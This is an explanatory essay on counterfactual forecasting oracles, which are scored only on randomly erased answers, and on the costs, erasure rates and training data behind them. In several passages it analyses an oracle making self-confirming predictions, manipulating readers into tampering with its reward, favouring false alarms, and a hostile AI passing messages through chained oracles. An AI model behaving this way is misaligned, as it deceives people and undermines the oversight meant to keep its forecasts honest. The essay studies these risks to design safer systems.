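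Short questions can also be less informative about what people want to know. If a company has a 30% chance of failing within 90 days and the risk is constant, its chance of failing tomorrow is about 0.4%. For such companies, 1,000 labels for 90-day questions would include about 300 failures, while 1,000 labels for one-day questions would include about four. An oracle can hardly learn what precedes a bankruptcy from four examples. Short questions therefore work best where the same process produces many outcomes a day, as with temperatures or sales, and worst for rare events that build up slowly.

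### Scoring against an interim target

A service can keep its long questions and score the erased answers early, against something that becomes available before the outcome. This interim target might be a market price or another forecaster's estimate a week later. It is a sound substitute if the later forecast is correct on average. Let P be the expected value of F given everything known after a week, still assuming an erasure. Averaged over all the news that the week might bring, P equals today's expected value:

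E(P|E) = E(F|E)

Under a quadratic score, an oracle scored against P therefore has the same best answer as one scored against F.

P also varies much less than F. For the company with a 30% chance of failure, the outcome is either 0 or 1 and has a variance of 0.21. If next week's forecast typically differs from 30% by five percentage points, its variance is 0.0025, which is 84 times smaller. Twelve such forecasts would give as precise an average as 1,000 outcomes, provided their errors are independent and average to zero. At ε = 1%, the service would need 19 days to get the twelve forecasts, compared with 1,090 days for the 1,000 outcomes. An interim target can thus reduce both the number of labels needed and the wait for each one, whereas shorter questions reduce only the wait.

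Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much a small language model loses by training on random results instead of correct answers, using school maths problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. Some runs rewarded the model for coming close to the correct answer. Others treated the answer as a percentage, drew 100 with that probability and 0 otherwise, and rewarded the model for coming close to the result. The model gave the correct answer about 75% of the time when it trained on the answers, and about 65% when it trained on the random results. With rewards only for correct formatting, it reached about 67.5%, so the random results were worse than no information about the answers, at least over 512 examples.

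Levy then trained small models on 512 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, using the current market price as the target so that there was no need to wait for outcomes. A model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the market prices than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Levy also measured success by closeness to market prices, so the experiment shows that the model learned to imitate the market but doesn't show that its forecasts matched events better.

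When Levy used final outcomes instead, the models ended up answering 50% to every question. This is weak evidence against outcomes, because those runs used different questions and a different way of looking up information. Levy also later regretted a feature of the training method that harms calibration. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) got good results from outcomes in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, where they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions that had already resolved.

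The main difficulty for an erasure scheme is keeping the oracle from influencing the interim target. Dai's condition that an answer must not causally influence its label applies to prices and forecasts as well as outcomes. If the later forecaster saw the erased answer and repeated it, every answer would earn a perfect score. The oracle's own later forecast is no better as a target, because an oracle that always said 50% would always agree with itself. And if the oracle could foresee that a high forecast would push the later one towards certainty, it would again be rewarded for self-confirming predictions.

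Hiding the answer from the later forecaster is not enough either. Rubi and Johannes expected people to rephrase the question or ask related ones, and they warned that the answers could reveal the hidden prediction. Suppose the service erases a forecast for one supplier but publishes forecasts for its main customers. Traders who read those will move the supplier's share price within hours, so the price will partly reflect the oracle's own forecasts. A second oracle causes the same problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that if people consult another oracle after an erasure, the first one no longer predicts a world without any oracle's influence. Final outcomes can be contaminated this way too, but prices and forecasts are more exposed because they respond directly to what people believe.

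A forecaster with no access to any of the oracle's answers would provide a safer target, as would a market whose traders don't use them. The oracle would still learn the target's errors. If the market consistently overstates the risk of failure by five percentage points, an oracle trained on its prices will learn 35% instead of 30%, and training on more prices will not correct the error. Han and colleagues insist on real outcomes for a similar reason, since a proxy leaves a gap between what the training rewards and what people want. The service could look for such a bias by leaving some questions unanswered until they resolve and comparing the early targets with the outcomes. It would need about 336 outcomes to detect a five-point bias at two standard errors, and collecting them would take 426 days at ε = 1%.

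## What do people lose when an answer is erased?

Suppose a lender has to decide today whether to lend to a company. The loan earns $10,000 if the company survives and loses $50,000 if it fails (the figures are invented). One in ten such companies fails, so a lender who knows nothing else should lend, and will earn $4,000 per application on average. Now suppose an oracle gives three quarters of the companies a 2% chance of failure and the rest a 34% chance. Loans to the riskier group lose $10,400 on average, so a lender who reads the forecasts turns those companies down and earns an average of $6,600 per application.

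An erasure therefore costs the lender $2,600 on average, or $26 per question when ε = 1%. Three quarters of erasures cost nothing, because the lender would have made the loan anyway, and the rest cost $10,400 each.

A service with ε = 1% loses more than 1% of its value, because when an answer is erased, people must also refrain from asking again.

### Why people may not ask again

Armstrong and O'Rourke justify their ban on consulting a second oracle by comparing two expected values. People want to know E(F|E₁,E₂), the expected value of the outcome F if both oracles' answers are erased (E₁ and E₂) and so neither influences events. But the first oracle is rewarded whenever E₁ occurs, whatever happens to the second answer, so its best answer is E(F|E₁). If people turn to a second oracle after every erasure, this answer is mostly a forecast of a world in which they have read the second oracle's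 answer.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation, one company earns 10 if nobody reads a forecast of its profit, and 7 plus 60% of the forecast if somebody does. A second oracle that correctly predicts the unread profit will answer 10, and the company will then earn 13 if people read that answer. At ε = 1%, they read it 99% of the time, so the first oracle should answer almost 13.

The effect is larger if people ask the same network again and get the same answer. The network then trains on profits that its own forecast has raised, so it raises the forecast, which raises the profits further. The forecast settles at about 17, close to the self-confirming prediction of 17.5. The company does earn about 17 when people read that forecast, so readers might be pleased. But the forecast is accurate because it influences the company, and the erasures were supposed to keep that influence out of the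 network's training.

In the comments on *Oracle paper*, the post that announced the design, a reader suggested a way to avoid banning people from asking again. The oracle could assume that all its future answers would also go unread. Armstrong replied that such an oracle would be predicting a world in which n answers in a row had been erased. If each answer has probability ε of being erased, that world has probability εⁿ, and he expected "very frustrated behaviours" from the person asking. He preferred to reduce ε.

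Letting people ask again is no better than erasing fewer answers. Suppose people may ask twice at ε = 10%, and the oracle receives a label only if both answers are erased. People then go without an answer 1% of the time, and 1% of questions yield a label. Asking once at ε = 1% gives the same figures without frustrating people by making them ask again. If a service with 100 questions a day allowed a second attempt at ε = 1%, it would get one label every 100 days on average. With a third attempt, it would get one about every 27 years.

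### How long a topic stays closed

The ban matters mainly because people ask overlapping questions. A lender, for example, may ask every Monday whether the same company will fail within the next 90 days, and each question covers nearly the same period as the last. If the service erases this week's answer but publishes next week's, people will learn most of what it hid. To keep to the ban, the service has to stop answering questions on the topic until the outcome is known.

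Suppose a topic comes up λ times a week, at random moments, and each erasure closes it for τ weeks. An open topic lasts 1/(ελ) weeks on average before an erasure closes it. The share of time for which it is closed is therefore

τ / (τ + 1/(ελ)) = ελτ / (1 + ελτ)

With a delay of 13 weeks, the formula gives these shares:

| How often the topic comes up | ε = 0.1% | ε = 1% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
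| Every 13 weeks | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| Every week | 1% | 12% | 57% |
| Every day | 8% | 48% | 90% |

If the service's 100 daily questions covered 700 topics, each coming up once a week, about 80 topics would be closed at any moment at ε = 1%. People would go without about 12% of their answers instead of 1%. The service would also collect fewer labels, about 320 a year instead of 365, because people couldn't ask questions on closed topics and so there would be no answers to erase.

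The losses also come in long runs, because each closure lasts a full quarter. A lender that asks a question every week has a 41% chance of at least one closure within a year. In the loan example, if a new application on the same topic arrived every week, an erasure would remove 13 answers and cost $33,800 on average instead of $2,600.

Short questions largely avoid this. At ε = 1%, a weekly question that resolves within a week stays closed only about 1% of the time.

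Deciding where a topic ends is harder because, as Rubi and Johannes warned, rephrased and related questions can leak the erased answer. If the service erases a forecast of a company's annual sales but publishes one for each quarter, anybody can add up the four. If it erases the chance of failure within 90 days but publishes 20% for 60 days and 40% for 120, the hidden figure must lie in between.

A service can reduce such leaks by defining topics broadly, but each topic then covers more questions and closes more often. If the service gets one question a week about a supplier and one about each of its four main customers, treating all five as one topic raises λ from 1 to 5. At ε = 1%, that topic is closed 39% of the time.

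Armstrong and O'Rourke's design offers a partial remedy, since one erasure can cover several questions. The reward becomes

R = I_E · (S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(F_m, o_m))

and a single draw either hides all m answers or lets people read them all. The five companies could share one weekly draw, which would bring the closed share back down to 12%. No published answer from that batch could reveal a hidden one. But people would have to submit their questions together, and a question that occurred to somebody on Tuesday would have to wait for the next batch.

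### Giving people a simpler forecast instead

Under the ban, people can still look at the company's accounts or ask a human analyst, provided the analyst does not rely on the oracle. They lose only the advantage of the oracle's answer over the best substitute.

The service could supply the substitute itself. Rubi and Johannes discuss replacing an oracle's prediction with fixed probabilities from a simpler one, to avoid having the oracle predict a world without oracles, where people would be under pressure to find another source of predictions. If the service did this after an erasure, people would read the simple forecast, and the oracle would learn to predict what happens when they do. Its own answer would still not affect the label, because its answer doesn't change the simple forecast.

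In the loan example, a fallback forecast that picked out half of the riskier companies would save the lender half of the $2,600. A fallback forecast can also make the oracle's answers more accurate when people read them. Suppose people see a fallback forecast of 10 for the simulated company after an erasure. The company then earns 13, so the oracle learns to answer 13. When people read that answer, the company earns 14.8, and the oracle misses by 1.8. An oracle trained with no forecast shown after erasures answers 10 and misses by 3.

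The designers would have to keep the oracle separate from the simple forecaster that replaces it. Rubi and Johannes warn of a risk if the oracle has any control over the choice of forecaster. A forecaster that learned from the oracle's published answers would also carry some of the oracle's influence back into the labels.

### When different people use different oracles

A service can enforce its own ban, but it cannot stop people from reading a rival's forecasts. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world in which nobody sees its answer but people do see the other oracle's. The two answers are then in equilibrium only if they are self-confirming. The design fails even though both companies follow it, because erasing one oracle's answer changes very little when people can still read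 the others'.

If k oracles each erase their answers independently with probability ε, people lose all k answers at once with probability εᵏ. For three oracles at ε = 10%, that is 0.1%. But when one of the three erases its answer, the other two both do the same only 1% of the time, so 99% of its labels come from cases where people have read at least one other oracle's forecast.

The size of the distortion depends on how similar the oracles are and how strongly people react to their forecasts. Suppose several oracles trained in the same way forecast the simulated company's profit, and people respond to one published forecast the same way as to several that agree. At ε = 10%, the forecasts settle at about 16 with two oracles and about 17 with three, compared with 10 for a single oracle. A smaller ε makes the distortion worse because the other oracles' forecasts are erased less often. Forecasts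 of next month's rainfall would not be distorted, because they don't affect how much rain falls.

Companies could restore the original design by sharing one random draw. After every oracle had answered, a public source would publish a random number, and each company would use it to decide which answers to hide. There would then be a probability ε that all the oracles' answers were hidden at once, as if there were only one oracle.

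To erase the same answers, the companies would have to agree on ε, the list of questions and the definition of a topic. Otherwise, one company could answer a question under a different name after its rival had hidden it. They would also have a strong reason to cheat, because a forecast of semiconductor prices is worth most to a trader when nobody else has one, and a shared erasure creates that situation.

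Even if everybody complied, a shared draw would leave customers without a backup. Somebody who consulted three independent oracles at ε = 10% would find no answer once in 1,000 questions. With a shared draw, that would happen once in ten. An agreement among the companies also wouldn't cover every source of influential forecasts. Rubi and Johannes note that many existing systems make predictions, some of them self-fulfilling, and that people can do the same without any machine, as in an asset bubble.

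### Keeping to an erasure when the answer is urgent

An organisation that asks 20 urgent questions a year has an 18% chance of losing at least one answer that year if the erasure probability ε is 1%, and an 88% chance if ε is 10%. The automatic scorer still has the erased answer, but somebody facing a bank run or an epidemic would have to leave it unread.

A study by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, offers some evidence of how people respond when a random draw denies them AI. METR paid 57 experienced software developers $50 an hour to work on their own open-source projects. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason.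 One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Some were less likely to complete a task once the draw had ruled out AI, and one completed none of those tasks.

An erasure scheme would ask less of people than METR's study did. The study randomly barred developers from using AI on half of their tasks, and it paid them a third of what an earlier study had, which METR thinks also put people off. Few people would abandon a useful forecaster over a 1% chance of getting no answer. But METR's developers held back the tasks for which AI mattered most to them, and an oracle's customers could likewise take their most important questions to a rival that never erases answers. The oracle would then receive few labels for the questions on which people most need it to be accurate.

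Exempting urgent questions from erasure has much the same result. It sets ε to zero for those questions, so the oracle gets no reward for answering them well and has to rely on what it has learned from less urgent ones.

Opening an erased answer during the wait is worse. If the service still scores the answer, its label may reflect what people did after reading it. If the service discards the label, the remaining labels may be biased. Suppose companies have a 30% chance of failing, and people break the rule by opening the forecasts for half of those that later fail, because they see signs of trouble. They open none of the others. Out of 100 erased forecasts, the service keeps labels for 15 failures and 70 survivals. An oracle trained on these labels will put the chance of failure at about 18% instead of 30%.

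Disasters can remove labels even if everyone follows the rules. One entrant in *Contest* proposed asking an oracle to predict future newspaper articles, partly to warn of disasters. The entrant added that the oracle could not predict any disaster severe enough to disable it or its scoring system, so its forecasts might give people a false sense of security.

### Insuring against erasure

A participant in the same contest suggested that an oracle's operators could compensate their clients through "erasure insurance", which would be affordable because erasures are rare.

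Erasure is in some ways an ideal risk to insure, because its probability is known exactly and is the same for every customer, and neither side can influence the draw or dispute its result. The fair premium is ε times the payout. For the lender who loses $2,600 on average, that is $26 per question, or $338 if the policy also covers the 12 weekly questions that the closure rules out. The service could insure its customers itself, since with about 365 erasures a year, total payouts for equal claims would typically vary by only 5%. A draw shared among several companies would make the total less predictable, because all the customers interested in a topic would claim at once.

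The size of the loss is harder to establish, because the erased answer stays hidden and the lender cannot prove that it would have prevented a bad loan. The policy would therefore have to pay a sum agreed in advance. Customers could choose that sum, since a larger payout would require a proportionally larger premium.

But the payout must not affect the outcome. If a struggling company asks about its chance of survival and receives $1 million after an erasure, the money may save it. The oracle would then learn how often companies survive when an insurer pays them. Paying after the outcome is known would help, though a company expecting the money might be able to borrow against it.

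The suggestion arose from a more serious problem, for which Armstrong awarded the participant cousin_it $150 in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* People might ask an oracle to predict a message they would write a week later. If that message could contain another oracle's prediction, a chain of oracles could pass messages back from much further ahead. A hostile AI that arose while the oracles were giving no answers could use the chain to influence the present. The proposed safeguard was to stop using all oracles for N days after an N-day forecast was erased, and the insurance would help pay for the interruption.

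That safeguard is far more disruptive than closing one topic. At ε = 1% and with 90-day questions, the service with 100 questions a day would have one erasure a day and be closed 99% of the time. To stay open 90% of the time, it would need an ε of about 0.0012%, or roughly one erasure for every 800 days of operation. The danger is mainly from oracles that write long messages, since a single probability can hardly carry a hostile message.

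Insurance only spreads the loss among customers. Their premiums can repay a lender for a bad loan, but they can't replace the missing forecast, and a payout is poor compensation for people who weren't allowed to see a flood warning.

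## How often should answers be erased?

Suppose each erasure costs c, which covers both the lost answer and the work of measuring the outcome. Each unit of squared error in an answer that people read costs a. By question t, the oracle has about εt labels and an excess squared error of about σ²/(εt). Over T questions, these errors add up to about σ² ln(T)/ε, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T is roughly ln T. Therefore

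total cost ≈ εTc + aσ² ln(T)/ε

The first term grows in proportion to ε and the second shrinks as 1/ε. Their sum is lowest where the two are equal, which gives the best erasure probability:

ε = √(aσ² ln(T)/(cT))

If a, c and σ² all equal 1, the best erasure rate is about 3% for T = 10,000 and 0.4% for T = 1,000,000. The number of questions grows 100 times, but the number of erasures grows only about 12 times, from roughly 300 to 3,700. The running example's 1% rate is best for about 117,000 questions, or a little over three years at 100 a day. Christiano's 0.001% would be best for about 260 billion questions.

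The formula slightly overstates the best rate because its estimate of the excess error, σ²/(εt), is very large before the first label arrives, while a sensible starting guess might be off by only about σ. Capping the excess error at σ² in that period lowers the two results to 2.3% and 0.28%.

The erasure rate ε doesn't need to be precise, since doubling or halving the best ε raises the total cost by only 25%. But erasing slightly too often is safer than erasing slightly too rarely. If the best rate is 3%, using 5% raises the total cost by 13%, while using 1% raises it by 67%.

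The ratio of a to c matters more, and it depends on how good a substitute people have for a lost answer. In the loan example, a lender without the oracle gives every company a 10% chance of failure. These forecasts have an expected squared error of 0.090, about a quarter more than the oracle's 0.071. If the same squared error does the same harm whether it comes from the lender or the oracle, and measuring the outcome is free, then c is about aσ²/4, and the best ε for 10,000 questions doubles to about 6%. If each erasure also prevents people from asking 12 more weekly questions on the topic, c is 13 times as large and the best ε falls to about 1.7%.

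An oracle with more to learn needs more erasures. Learning 26 unrelated quantities from 10,000 questions amounts to 26 separate problems with about 385 questions each. If a, c and σ² are again equal to 1, the best erasure rate is about 12%.

The service can also vary ε over time. Early labels are more useful because they improve all the answers that follow. If labels arrived immediately and the world never changed, the plan with the lowest total cost for 10,000 questions would be to erase only the first 100 answers. That would cost about 200, compared with about 600 for a constant 3%. But the first 100 people would all go without an answer, and there would be no new labels to update the oracle if the world later changed. The service could instead erase the answer to question t with probability √(aσ²/(2ct)), which is 7% at the hundredth question and 0.7% at the ten-thousandth. This costs about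 280, and the service doesn't need to know in advance how many questions people will ask.

### Slower learning and changing conditions

These results assume that the cost of error falls as 1/n, where n is the number of labels. In the worst case for a forecaster that chooses among experts, it falls only as 1/√n. If the excess cost at question t is b/√(εt), the total becomes

εTc + 2b√(T/ε)

This is lowest at ε = (b/c)^(2/3) / T^(1/3), so the best number of erasures, εT, grows as T^(2/3). With all the constants equal to 1, the two cases compare as follows:

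| Questions | Best ε if error falls as 1/n | Erasures | Best ε if error falls as 1/√n | Erasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.0% | 300 | 4.6% | 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.1% | 1,070 | 2.2% | 2,150 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4% | 3,700 | 1.0% | 10,000 |

No learning method can avoid this growth in the worst case. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* shows that this holds even when the experts' losses vary little, although the lower bound on regret is then smaller. The exponent also stays the same if the learner can ask for the best option in advance, as Russo and colleagues allow. With k such queries at random times, the regret with K experts is at most 2T² log K/k² for large enough k. If each query has a fixed cost, the k that minimises the total query cost plus this bound still grows as T^(2/3).

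In both columns of the table, the best ε approaches zero as the number of questions grows. Drift prevents this. Suppose only the last W questions are informative, so that the oracle always has about εW useful labels. The average cost per question is then

εc + aσ²/(εW)

and the best erasure probability is

ε = √(aσ²/(cW))

With the constants equal to 1 and W = 1,000, this is about 3%. The total number of questions, T, no longer appears in the formula, so the service should keep erasing about 3% of answers however long it runs.

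At 100 questions a day, 1,000 questions take only ten days, so this example suits outcomes that become known quickly. For the 90-day questions, the earlier model of drift is more useful. Adding the cost of erasures to it gives

ε = (a²vσ²/(3c²N))^(1/3)

For N = 100 questions a day, a daily drift variance of v = 0.001 and the other constants equal to 1, the best erasure rate is about 1.5%. The delay doesn't affect this result, because the error from waiting is the same at every ε. A busier service can erase a smaller share of its answers, since it collects more labels before they go out of date. At 10,000 questions a day, the best rate would be about 0.3%.

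### Withholding risk scores from patients

Medicine has a closely related problem. Doctors use risk scores to decide whom to treat, and treatment changes the outcomes that statisticians would use to update the scores. *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2025) proposes withholding the score from a "holdout set" of patients and using their outcomes to fit the next version.

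Their deliberately exaggerated example shows what can go wrong without one. A group of pregnant women has a 60% risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. A risk score alerts doctors, who give nearly all of these women aspirin, and the risk drops to 2%. If statisticians then refit the score to the new outcomes, these women get low scores. Doctors stop giving them special attention, and their risk rises to perhaps 70%, which is higher than if there had never been a score. This score prevents the outcome it predicts, unlike the company forecast of 95%, which caused the failure it predicted, but both predictions altered their own training data.

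For a population of N patients, of whom n are in the holdout set, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

Here k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n others. The first term is the cost of withholding scores, like εTc above, and the second falls as the model improves. If k₂(n) = b/n for some constant b, the best size is n = √(bN/k₁). This has the same form as the lowest-cost plan for an unchanging world, which is to erase a block of answers first and then stop. More generally, the best holdout set is larger than the smallest one that yields a score as good as ordinary care.

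They also find that when risks drift and hospitals can choose how often to refit the score, the lowest achievable cost grows as N^(2/3). In the drift model for the oracle, the number of erasures per day grows at the same rate, because the best ε shrinks as 1/N^(1/3). If hospitals never update the score, or refit it to patients whose doctors had already used it, the cost grows at least in proportion to N. These results assume that risks change gradually and that a more accurate score leads to better treatment.

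Their worked example is ASPRE, a real score that estimates the risk of pre-eclampsia from early ultrasound scans and other measurements. They assume 80,000 pregnancies a year, a new version of the score every five years, and aspirin for the 10% of women with the highest scores. The best holdout set contains 12,684 of the roughly 400,000 pregnancies, or 3.2%, with a 90% confidence interval from 10,811 to 14,556. The expected risk of pre-eclampsia is 2.354% for women in the holdout set and 2.034% for the others, which gives an expected total of 8,177 cases in five years.

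The difference in risk means about 41 additional cases among the women without scores. A second estimation method, which makes fewer assumptions about how the score improves with more data, gives a best size of 13,313 and almost the same number of cases. As with ε, the exact size matters little near the optimum, and in an earlier version of the paper Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring toward a holdout set that is too large. They didn't have access to the original ASPRE data and estimated the improvement from synthetic data, so the 3.2% is more an illustration of the method than a guide to practice. They recommend withholding scores late in each five-year period, so that the data are recent when the new version is introduced.

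An average can hide what happens to an individual. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that a lower total number of cases may not justify withholding scores, particularly without informed consent, and that withholding them must not expose patients to an unacceptable risk of harm. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that if even one missing score is unacceptable, k₁ is infinite and a holdout set is impossible, but they reply that everybody then has to rely on a worse score. The same choice arises with an oracle. If nobody may ever lose a flood warning, c is infinite and the best ε for flood questions is zero.

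### Why a tiny ε weakens the incentive to be accurate

An oracle that responds only to its expected score gives the same best answer at any ε. But a real system may respond to other things too, and a small ε makes the score less important relative to them. Suppose further research would raise the oracle's expected score by 0.01 when its answer is erased. At ε = 0.1%, the research adds only 0.00001 to its expected reward. If the developers also deduct 0.0001 for the computing time, the oracle's expected reward is higher if it skips the research. The research increases expected reward only when ε exceeds 1%.

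The developers can solve this particular problem by deducting for computing time only when an answer is erased, so that ε reduces both amounts equally. They could also multiply the scores by 1/ε. At ε = 0.1%, each score would then be 1,000 times as large, and the improvement would again be worth 0.01 per question. But under the basic policy-gradient method, a single erased answer would also change the system 1,000 times as much, which would make learning erratic.

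A similar problem arises if developers also train the system on user ratings of the answers people read. At ε = 0.1%, there could be 999 ratings for every label, and users may prefer confident forecasts to accurate ones. Those ratings would also once again reward the system for influencing readers. Dai's remedy of skipping the update whenever someone reads the answer prevents both problems, if developers apply it to all their training and not only to the accuracy score.

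A small ε also leaves less room for mistakes in the design. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that an oracle gains nothing from its read answers. Suppose instead that a manipulative answer has a one in 10,000 chance of getting its reader to tamper with the system and give the oracle a reward of 1. That chance is worth 0.0001 in expected reward, ten times as much as the improvement in accuracy at ε = 0.1%. At ε = 10%, the improvement is worth 0.001, ten times as much as the manipulation. Multiplying the scores by 1/ε may not help, because a reader who can tamper with the reward might set it to the new maximum.

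These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how large such influences would be in a real oracle. Judging by them, the cost formula seems useful as a guide only when it gives a moderate ε. For a service with a million questions, erasing 1% of answers instead of 0.4% might be worthwhile, because it would make the incentive to be accurate more than twice as strong while raising the total cost by about 53%.

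### When rare scoring saves money

For some questions, a small ε is an advantage. Sandfort, who entered the competition announced in *Contest*, proposed a way to turn any low-bandwidth oracle into a counterfactual one. A low-bandwidth oracle must choose its answer from a short list, which leaves it little room to manipulate readers. In Sandfort's version, when the oracle's answer is erased, people try out an answer picked at random from the list. The oracle earns that answer's score only if it had chosen it too.

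When erasures are rare, people almost never have to carry out the scoring, so they can ask many oracles in sequence. Sandfort did not claim that rare erasures make a low-bandwidth oracle safer. His example was advice on building a better computer processor. Each oracle adds a short piece of advice to what the previous ones have given. If an erasure occurs, the process stops, and people build a processor from the advice so far and measure its performance. If none occurs, they receive the whole series, which Sandfort considered much safer than equally long advice from a single oracle.

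Suppose the series has 20 answers and building a test processor costs $10 million. At ε = 0.1%, people receive the full series 98% of the time, and the expected cost of testing is about $200,000. At ε = 10%, they receive it only 12% of the time, and the expected cost is about $8.8 million. The cost formula also favors a small ε when erasures are expensive, since making each erasure 100 times as expensive reduces the best ε to a tenth of its previous value.

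However, this works only if the oracles already know a great deal about processors. At ε = 0.1%, about 50 series would produce a single test. Under Sandfort's rule, most tests would not reward the oracle whose answer was erased, because with 32 possible answers the random choice matches the oracle's only once in 32 erasures. A system that learns from outcomes instead of rewards could use every test, since each shows how well a random answer worked, but it would have very few. Expensive scoring therefore suits an oracle that learned most of what it knows elsewhere and needs erasures mainly as an incentive. A tiny ε is also most fragile with such an oracle, because the incentive it provides is so weak.

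### Different rates for different questions

A service that handles both cheap and expensive questions doesn't have to use the same ε for all of them. If it sets the rate ε(q) for a question q before the oracle answers, the expected reward for an answer o is

ε(q) · E[S(F, o) | E]

The rate is the same for every possible answer to that question, so it does not affect which answer is best.

This is no longer true if the rate depends on the answer. Suppose a service erases 1% of forecasts but never erases one that puts a company's chance of failure above 90%, because people urgently need such warnings. For a company with a 30% chance of failure, the accurate forecast has an expected reward of 0.01 × (−0.21) = −0.0021. A forecast of 95% is never erased, so its reward is zero, which is higher. The exemption would favor false alarms, and publishing one might ruin the company, as in the original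 example. Adding 1 to every score would not solve the problem, because the oracle would then gain by giving answers that are more likely to be erased.

An oracle that skips the update when its answer is read would earn nothing from a false alarm. But if it started giving false alarms for some kind of company by mistake, it would never receive a label to correct them. The service may therefore erase answers less often when the question is urgent, but not when the answer is alarming.

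Varying the erasure rate by question changes which labels the oracle gets. Suppose 90% of questions are routine and 10% are urgent, and erasing an urgent answer does 25 times as much harm as erasing a routine one. If outcomes are equally variable in both groups, the best rates are inversely proportional to the square root of the harm, for example 5% for routine questions and 1% for urgent ones. Out of 10,000 questions, the service then collects about 450 routine labels and 10 urgent ones.

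Suppose urgent cases make up 10% of the total, and companies fail in 50% of them and in 10% of the routine ones. The overall failure rate is then 14%, but the simple average of the labels is only 10.9%, because urgent cases make up only about 2% of the labels. An oracle can still learn both rates correctly if it can tell the two kinds of question apart and has enough labels for each. If it has to compromise between them, it will fit the routine questions too closely.

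The service can correct this by giving each label a weight of 1/ε(q), here 20 for routine labels and 100 for urgent ones. A question then has probability ε(q) of receiving the weight 1/ε(q), so its average weight is 1 whatever its rate. The weighted average of the labels is

(450 × 20 × 0.10 + 10 × 100 × 0.50) / (450 × 20 + 10 × 100) = 14%

The unequal weights increase the variance of the estimate. One more failure among the ten urgent labels would raise it by a percentage point. If outcomes are equally variable in both groups, the 460 weighted labels are only as informative as about 357 equally weighted ones. The unequal rates still save money, because their erasures cost 700 in total, while collecting 357 labels at a single rate would cost about 1,210. But the weights become unmanageably large if ε(q) is too small, and no weight can correct for a rate of zero.

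The service could also erase more answers to the questions that would teach the oracle most. The forecaster in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* chooses its labels in a similar way. For one of the paper's simulated problems, the theory predicts that ten times as many labels reduce the regret per question about fivefold if the forecaster takes every label, and tenfold if it chooses them. An erasure scheme could get some of this benefit by raising ε for questions on which the forecasts of a few fixed models differ, using models that the oracle cannot influence. The service would have to set ε before the oracle answers and keep the models' forecasts from anyone who could affect the outcome.

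## Can past data or shared labels replace most erasures?

At 100 questions a day and an erasure probability ε of 1%, the service needs about 27 years to collect 10,000 labels. Historical records already contain far more outcomes. In the forum discussion where Trazzi predicted very slow learning, Dai suggested training the oracle on existing data until it predicted usefully, then using erased episodes to keep it current as the world changed. Trazzi agreed that this should work. Training on existing data first also addresses his worry that an untrained oracle would send its readers random messages before its first erasure.

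### Training on resolved questions

Forecasting researchers now routinely do the first half of what Dai suggested. They take a question whose outcome they already know, give a language model only information from before that outcome, and reward its answer with a proper scoring rule. They usually report the Brier score, the squared error of a probability. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

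Turtel and colleagues trained their model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket and about 100,000 software-generated ones. On 1,265 later questions, the combined forecast from seven runs of the model scored 0.190, where lower is better, compared with 0.215 before training and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, which is probably far larger. Polymarket's own prices were much more accurate, at 0.151. A single model trained on only the 10,000 Polymarket questions scored 0.199.

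In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) made their questions from old news because they considered waiting for events too slow. A language model wrote three questions about each of about 248,000 articles, taking the answers from the article, and 52,183 questions remained after filtering. An 8-billion-parameter model trained mainly on these had a better Brier score than a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model on 302 questions from May to August 2025. In a separate test, results kept improving as they added questions. At ε = 1%, the service would need 143 years to collect 52,183 labels.

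*Future-as-Label* (2026) reports a similar advantage over a 235-billion-parameter model, both on 500 generated questions and on 293 from the forecasting platform Metaculus.

Training on smaller datasets seems to improve a model's calibration more than its insight. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2,113 Polymarket questions and let it search the web, filtering out anything published after the forecast date. The average gap between its stated probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from 0.185 to 0.128. On 265 test questions it scored 0.254 (lower is better), just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, and the market prices scored 0.189. The questions were hard, since they excluded any that market prices showed as nearly settled, but even so, the model mainly learned to be less overconfident.

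The information a model receives also matters. Afifi and colleagues describe earlier work by Jeen and others, who trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 questions. Training raised its score by seven points when each question came with background research and by three points without it.

### How good AI forecasters are now

The best AI systems have almost caught up with strong human forecasters, largely because companies have built better language models. Metaculus compares a team of its best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, on a scale where zero means equal accuracy. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the later score. Nine of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot.

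Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them in July 2026. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate from those.

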